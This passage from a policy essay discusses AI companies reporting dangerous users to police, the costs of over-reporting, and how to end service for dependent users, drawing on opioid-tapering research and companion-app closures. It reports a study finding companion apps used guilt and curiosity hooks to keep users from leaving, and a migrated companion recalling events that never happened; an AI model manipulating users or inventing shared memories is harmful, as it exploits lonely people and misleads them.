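Banning her was still right. A company can't keep helping someone who may be planning a shooting just to watch them. But a ban protects the public only to the extent that the person needed that chatbot, and people have planned shootings without one. Before closing the account, or at the latest on the same day, the company should therefore decide whether to call the police, while the reviewers still have the whole case in front of them. If the police ask it to keep the account open briefly, it should at least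 block any help with weapons.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT end chats in which someone fixates on violence. Anthropic's instruction to Claude favors continuing the conversation when harm may be imminent. A long conversation can feed a violent fantasy, but an abrupt ending may leave an angry person with nobody trying to calm them down. A company can interrupt the fantasy and still offer the limited crisis conversation, which is roughly what the Canadian bill would require.

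A referral also limits what the ban notice can include, because the company shouldn't tell someone who may be planning a murder that the police are coming. The Canadian bill would expressly forbid social media companies, but not chatbot providers, from telling users about reports to the police.

### What over-reporting costs

Because attackers are extremely rare, a company that responded to Tumbler Ridge by reporting anyone who worried its staff would probably report mostly people who were not planning an attack. In another invented example, a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a serious attack. Its detector and reviewers together catch 80 of them and wrongly report 1 in every 100,000 other users, or about 1,000 people. Only about 7% of the people reported are planning an attack.

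The company then loosens its criteria. It now catches 90 attackers but wrongly reports 1 in 10,000 other users, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than 1% of its reports identify an attacker, and each extra attacker it catches comes with about 900 more reports about innocent people. Preventing ten more attacks could still justify this if each report led only to a short conversation at the door. But police visits to people in distress sometimes end in injury or death, and officers who get a hundred useless reports may not hurry to the next one.

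OpenAI's reviewers may have the same problem before a case reaches the police. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. If the company flags more chats without hiring more reviewers, the team may take longer to reach the dangerous ones.

People may also stop confiding in the chatbot, a worry Huxiu raises about the Florida case and therapists raised about *Tarasoff*. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might accept a suggestion to get help, but the chatbot won't make one if he is afraid to mention them. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that laws requiring therapists to warn of dangerous patients had raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients kept quiet or therapists avoided the riskiest ones. That is only one study, and the effect of such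 a law is hard to separate from everything else that changes in a state, but it is a good reason not to assume that more reporting always saves lives.

This concern is even stronger when only the user is at risk. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI directs suicidal users to professional help and doesn't refer them to the police. It may also notify a teenager's parents in rare cases of acute distress, and in April 2026 it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. Many people would rather hear from someone close to them than from the police.

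Heavy penalties could push companies to report too much. The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would do this in Canada. The fear is somewhat overstated, because the bill doesn't order companies to report anyone. But companies already have a reason to report too readily if missing one killer brings lawsuits and a thousand needless police visits bring hardly any.

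Outsiders can't yet tell whether companies report too much or too little to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to compare them with (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so. OpenAI plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027. The most useful figure in them would be the number of referrals that led police to a weapon, a victim who needed protection, or a person who agreed to get help.

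## Ending service for people who depend on it

Most people who lose access to an AI service are in no immediate danger, but some lose something they can't easily replace. How a provider can soften the loss depends on what the person used the service for.

### What dependent users lose

A widower who talks to an AI companion every evening depends on it emotionally. If the provider ends his access, he loses the routine, the company and the feeling that somebody remembers his wife's name. He could open another chatbot within minutes, but it would feel like a stranger. He needs time to adjust, a chance to say goodbye if he wants one, and other people to talk to.

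People who depend on a service for practical help are usually happy with any substitute that works. A woman who has trouble finding words after a stroke might use Claude to turn fragments into sentences, and a freelancer might use it on every contract. If the service ends before they have a replacement, she loses independence and the freelancer loses income, so both need the old service to keep running until the new one works. A two-day gap could be serious if a letter about the woman's benefits arrives on the first day.

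Other people depend on records that exist only in their account, such as a novelist's notes or a diary of seizures that a patient shows to a neurologist. They could lose these for good unless they get a copy. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined the public pages of 93 services, most of which preserve or imitate dead people or pets. For 77 of the services, those pages gave little information about deleting or exporting data. Some of these services may offer an export that only account holders can see, but a daughter about to upload the only recordings of her mother's voice couldn't tell from the public pages whether she could get them back.

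Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) read the terms and privacy policies of six romantic AI services for *The Governance of Intimacy* and found that the companies kept broad powers to remove content or close accounts. One service, Nomi, promises to delete data immediately and permanently. That protects a user who asks for deletion, but if a company also did this whenever it banned someone, it could never fully reverse a mistaken ban.

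One person may depend on the same account in all of these ways, and the company can't tell that from their hours of use. It could ask in the closure notice what the person couldn't manage without, and staff could start with the people who have the most to lose.

### What happened when patients lost their opioids

There is far more evidence about losing access to a drug than about losing access to a chatbot. In 2016 an American guideline recommended reducing patients' doses of opioid painkillers if the harms outweighed the benefits. Some states and health systems then set strict dose limits with few exceptions, according to *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022).

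By April 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration had received reports of severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain, distress and suicide among patients whose doctors had stopped their opioids suddenly or cut the dose too fast. The FDA (2019) told doctors not to stop opioids abruptly in anyone physically dependent on them. In general, they should lower the dose by no more than 10% to 25% every two to four weeks. If each step is a share of the starting dose, that takes roughly two to nine months. The FDA also said no single schedule suits everyone, so a doctor may need to pause, or return to the earlier dose and try again more slowly. Patients who need mental health support should have it before the first reduction.

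Oliva, Bowe and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment, and overdose*, studied 1,394,102 patients of the US veterans' health service who had an opioid prescription. About 800,000 of them stopped treatment. Across the whole group, 2,887 people died of an overdose or suicide, or about 1 in 480. Patients who stopped had a higher death rate, especially if they had taken opioids for a long time:

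| Time on opioids before stopping | Rate of death from overdose or suicide, compared with not stopping |
|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 1.67 times |
| 31 to 90 days | 2.80 times |
| 91 to 400 days | 3.95 times |
| More than 400 days | 6.77 times |

Death rates seemed to rise immediately after patients stopped and to fall over the next three to twelve months. They also rose just after patients started.

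Researchers have also linked gradual reductions to harm. In *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis*, Agnoli, Xing and colleagues (2021) studied tapering, or lowering a dose in steps. They used insurance records for 113,618 patients who had taken a stable, fairly high opioid dose for a year (UC Davis Health, *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose*, 2021). They counted emergency visits and hospital admissions for overdose, drunkenness or withdrawal, and for mental health crises such as a suicide attempt. According to Physician's Weekly, there were 9.3 overdose events for every 100 patients followed for a year after a taper, compared with 5.5 without one. Mental health crises were roughly twice as common after a taper. Faster tapers carried more risk, but Agnoli and colleagues didn't think the danger was limited to them.

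The higher risk may also last. *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022) compared rates of overdose or withdrawal and of mental health crises among 19,377 patients before a taper and in the second year after it began. Both rates were more than 50% higher in the later period.

All of these studies are observational, so the reductions may not have caused the harm. Doctors may cut the dose of patients who seem to be misusing their pills, and those patients were already more likely to overdose. Oliva and colleagues warn against assuming that stopping caused the deaths they counted.

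Larochelle and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding patients with signs of misuse and analysing the records of 199,836 others as if they had taken part in a trial. Over about ten months, an estimated 0.96% of patients on a stable dose had an opioid overdose, suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. The figure was 1.10% with a taper and 1.28% with a sudden stop. Tapering was associated with roughly one extra case per 700 patients. The larger difference for stopping suddenly could be due to chance, partly because few patients stopped that way.

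Some patients seem to do better on lower doses of opioids. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* reports fewer overdoses among patients new to long-term, high-dose opioid use who began a taper within three months. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, a study in British Columbia, links stopping to more overdoses, but links tapering to fewer among people with a diagnosed opioid use disorder who had not recently received medication for it. Reviewing mixed evidence for its prescribing guideline, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cites a study that linked stopping to more suicides but fewer overdoses (CDC 2022).

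The case against stopping suddenly after long use is therefore fairly strong, but it is far less clear how much tapering reduces the harm.

Nobody has shown that losing a chatbot causes harm comparable to suddenly stopping opioids. Someone who does so may vomit, ache and lose sleep, and may later die from a dose their body used to tolerate. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, though they had volunteered and knew when they could start again. An AI company shouldn't apply a death rate or a nine-month schedule from opioid research to chatbots. But it could sensibly arrange support before it ends a service, and give the most attention to the people who have used it longest.

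The FDA also warns that patients in pain or withdrawal may look for opioids elsewhere, and that others may mistake this for abuse. Similarly, a banned user who opens a second account to get back to an AI companion could look like a scammer evading a ban. The company should find out why the user returned before punishing them again.

### When AI companions changed or closed

In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed its romantic and intimate features after Italy's data protection authority took action. Users kept their accounts, but some felt that the companion they knew was gone. Yuan and colleagues cite research describing their grief and anger. A month later, the company restored the old version for people who had signed up before February.

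China's companion closures in 2026 affected several services at once. Before and around the date when the country's new rules took effect, three large companies retired features that let people create and talk to their own AI characters. Yuan and colleagues analysed 89 posts about the changes on the social network RedNote, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. They also compared the companies' arrangements, using published notices and news reports:

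| Service | Characters retired | Notice | Access to old chats afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 30 June | Date unknown | Chats no longer displayed |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 15 July | Reported by 4 July | Viewing and saving until 15 October |
| Qianwen (Alibaba) | 10 or 15 July, depending on the notice | Reported by 4 July | None promised |

Doubao users thus had about eleven days to prepare, but another three months to save their chats. Someone too upset to save them in July could come back in September. Qianwen's users had to save theirs before the closure. ByteDance suggested screenshots or a text export, although one user complained that Doubao had no option to export conversations. Screenshots are a poor way to save three years of daily chats, and they are hard to search or use with a screen reader.

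Saving the chats often didn't bring the companion back. One user compared moving the records to another service to losing a lover for a second time. Some users found that the new service stored their history but didn't use it at the right moment. One companion began to mention shared events that had never happened. Others still used affectionate words but no longer sounded warm. A version that only replied could feel like someone else if the original had often sent the first message.

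The model, the memory system and the app's features determine what a companion says next, but an export usually includes only the old chats and perhaps the character's settings. Moving a companion to another app did work for some people, including a user whose companion still talked naturally and remembered details from earlier conversations.

Some users tried to rebuild their companions on models they ran at home, which takes equipment and skill. One user who received this suggestion replied that they didn't own a computer. Other users connected their own app to a company's model through an API, but the company could withdraw that access too.

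These accounts can't show how common any of this was, because people who grieve in public may differ from those who quietly delete the app. Of the 120 posts the researchers had selected, 31 were no longer accessible by the time they collected the discussions. Not everyone wanted to rebuild; one person wrote about saying goodbye and relying on themselves from then on.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

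Users can also become strongly attached to a general-purpose chatbot. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after users protested. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X from 6,270 accounts that had used the hashtag #keep4o. Some posts gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes, and a post could give two. Of these posts, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the style or quality of the model's replies, 28% the lack of an equivalent, and 11% personalised support or a history of working together.

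Surprisingly, slightly more of the posts that made a demand asked OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility (46%) than asked for access to GPT-4o (42%). Another 12% asked for a fairer transition, and about 1% for compensation or another specific remedy. OpenAI could have met some of the most common demands without keeping GPT-4o running.

Daily posts peaked around the February retirement, not after the sudden removal in August, so two weeks' notice didn't end the opposition. This doesn't show that the notice failed, because the campaign had had six months to grow and the number of posts is a poor measure of how distressed people were. The accounts averaged almost ten posts each, so a committed minority may have shaped the results. The percentages are also rough, because Wu used an AI model to sort the posts and has so far reported checks only on the reasons,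 using a sample of 200.

### Character.AI's reduced hours for teenagers

Character.AI tried a more gradual cutoff. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by November 25. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit in steps.

A cap like this works as a taper only for the heaviest users. A teenager who chatted for four hours a day would lose half that time immediately, while one who chatted for 40 minutes might notice nothing until the cap fell below 40 minutes or the chats ended. To taper properly, the company would have to gradually reduce each person's time from their usual amount.

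Four weeks was a reasonable compromise for children. A longer period would have given attached teenagers more time to adjust, but it would also have kept children in conversations the company had decided they shouldn't have. A company closing a harmless companion for adults has less reason to hurry.

### Making the ending easier

Longer notice helps people with practical needs the most. Two weeks may be enough to learn a new app, but a business that has built its software around one model could need three months. Emotionally dependent users can use the time to prepare, though some may find the countdown painful. Notice is also expensive if the company has to keep an old model running. Letting people read their old chats costs much less, because the company has to store the chats but not run the model. A company that can offer only a few weeks' notice could still give users several months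 to look through their records, as ByteDance did.

Gradually reducing service makes little sense for someone with a practical need. A blind man who relies on a chatbot to read his letters needs full service until he has a replacement. Gradual reduction might help someone who is emotionally dependent, but nobody has shown that it works better than a clear end date. A company closing a companion chatbot for adults could test this by giving everyone the same notice, asking for volunteers, and gradually reducing daily time for a randomly chosen half of them. It could then compare how lonely and distressed the two groups were before the closure and three months after it.

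Some users will want one last conversation with a companion. The company should offer it but never require it, and should control it carefully. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas describes a study of five popular companion apps. In nearly 40% of goodbyes, the apps used emotionally manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty. The most effective was to arouse curiosity, for instance by mentioning a selfie the user hadn't seen. People stayed longer but didn't enjoy it more.

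A closing conversation should therefore not include pleading, claims of suffering or hints of a secret still to come, and it should end when the user wants to leave. The company should explain the closure in its own name, so that the user doesn't think the companion chose to go. It should also avoid jokes. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which was unlikely to comfort anyone attached to it.

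The company should provide an export in two forms: a readable document, arranged by date and compatible with screen readers, and a file that another service can import, including character settings and stored memories. It should return uploaded photographs and recordings as the original files. If anything is missing, the company should tell the user before it deletes the account. These measures matter most to people who depend on their records, and they would help almost everyone else.

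Transferring a disabled user's preferences and instructions to another service can save them days of work. Someone moving an AI companion also needs to know what won't carry over, such as its voice or its ability to send the first message. Neither company should promise that the companion will be the same. The old provider should also suggest at least one competitor. Doubao's notice pointed people who wanted to create new characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, and some users suspected that the company had closed the old feature to push them there.

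Human support is the most expensive protection and the hardest to replace with software. A technician could help the woman recovering from a stroke set up a new writing tool, and a trained listener could help the widower find a local bereavement group. If a companion service with two million users closes and 1% of them ask for a half-hour call, the calls would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people. A large company could afford that, but a small one that has run out of money probably couldn't, so before its last month it should arrange for a charity to help users.

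### When a dependent user is banned for misuse

A user who has broken no rule should be able to get any of these protections that would help. So should most people who lose access over something minor, such as a VPN. After serious misuse, the company should withhold whatever would let the misuse continue:

| Protection | User who has done nothing wrong | User banned for serious misuse |
|---|---|---|
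| Longer notice | Yes | No, if it would leave time for more harm |
| Gradual reduction | Yes, if it might ease an emotional loss | No |
| Closing conversation | If the user wants it | Only if it can't assist the misuse |
| Export | Everything | Everything except illegal or dangerous material and victims' data |
| Transfer | Active help | Their own files, but no introduction to another provider |
| Human support | Yes | Yes, for safety and essential daily tasks |

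Suppose a user named Martin lost most of his sight at 50. ChatGPT reads him his post, keeps a list of his medicines and talks to him most evenings as a character he calls Rose. Martin has also been using it to write love letters to widows and ask them for money. OpenAI's investigators have read the conversations, and a victim's complaint matches them.

OpenAI should stop the model from writing anything for Martin that same day. That includes Rose, since a character that writes affectionate messages is what he needs for the scam. OpenAI shouldn't taper these chats or give him notice, because he could take someone's savings in the meantime. Losing Rose may hurt him badly, so he should still have access to the limited crisis conversation and a human helpline.

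He would still need a way to read his post. OpenAI could leave him a restricted service for two weeks that reads printed letters aloud but can't write replies, search the web or remember anything. He might use it to read a letter from a victim, but ordinary screen-reading software could do much the same, so the extra risk is small. During those two weeks, support staff should help him set up a free reading app on his phone. OpenAI wouldn't have to ask for proof that he is blind, because a sighted scammer would gain almost nothing from the restricted service.

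Martin should get his medicine list on the first day, in a form his phone can read aloud. He should also get his notes and his chats with Rose, but not the scam letters or the widows' names and bank details, which OpenAI may need to keep for the police. OpenAI shouldn't recommend him to another chatbot company, though he can take his files wherever he likes.

If the only evidence against Martin were a classifier's score, OpenAI should suspend the writing features, keep the reading service open and have someone review the case that day. If the reviewer clears him, OpenAI should restore everything, including Rose with her memories intact.

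The answer would change if OpenAI had good evidence that Martin was planning to poison someone. The reading service could help him do that by reading out a pesticide label, so OpenAI should then close that too. OpenAI could still send him his medicine list and ask a local sight-loss charity to help with his post, without telling the charity why he lost his account.
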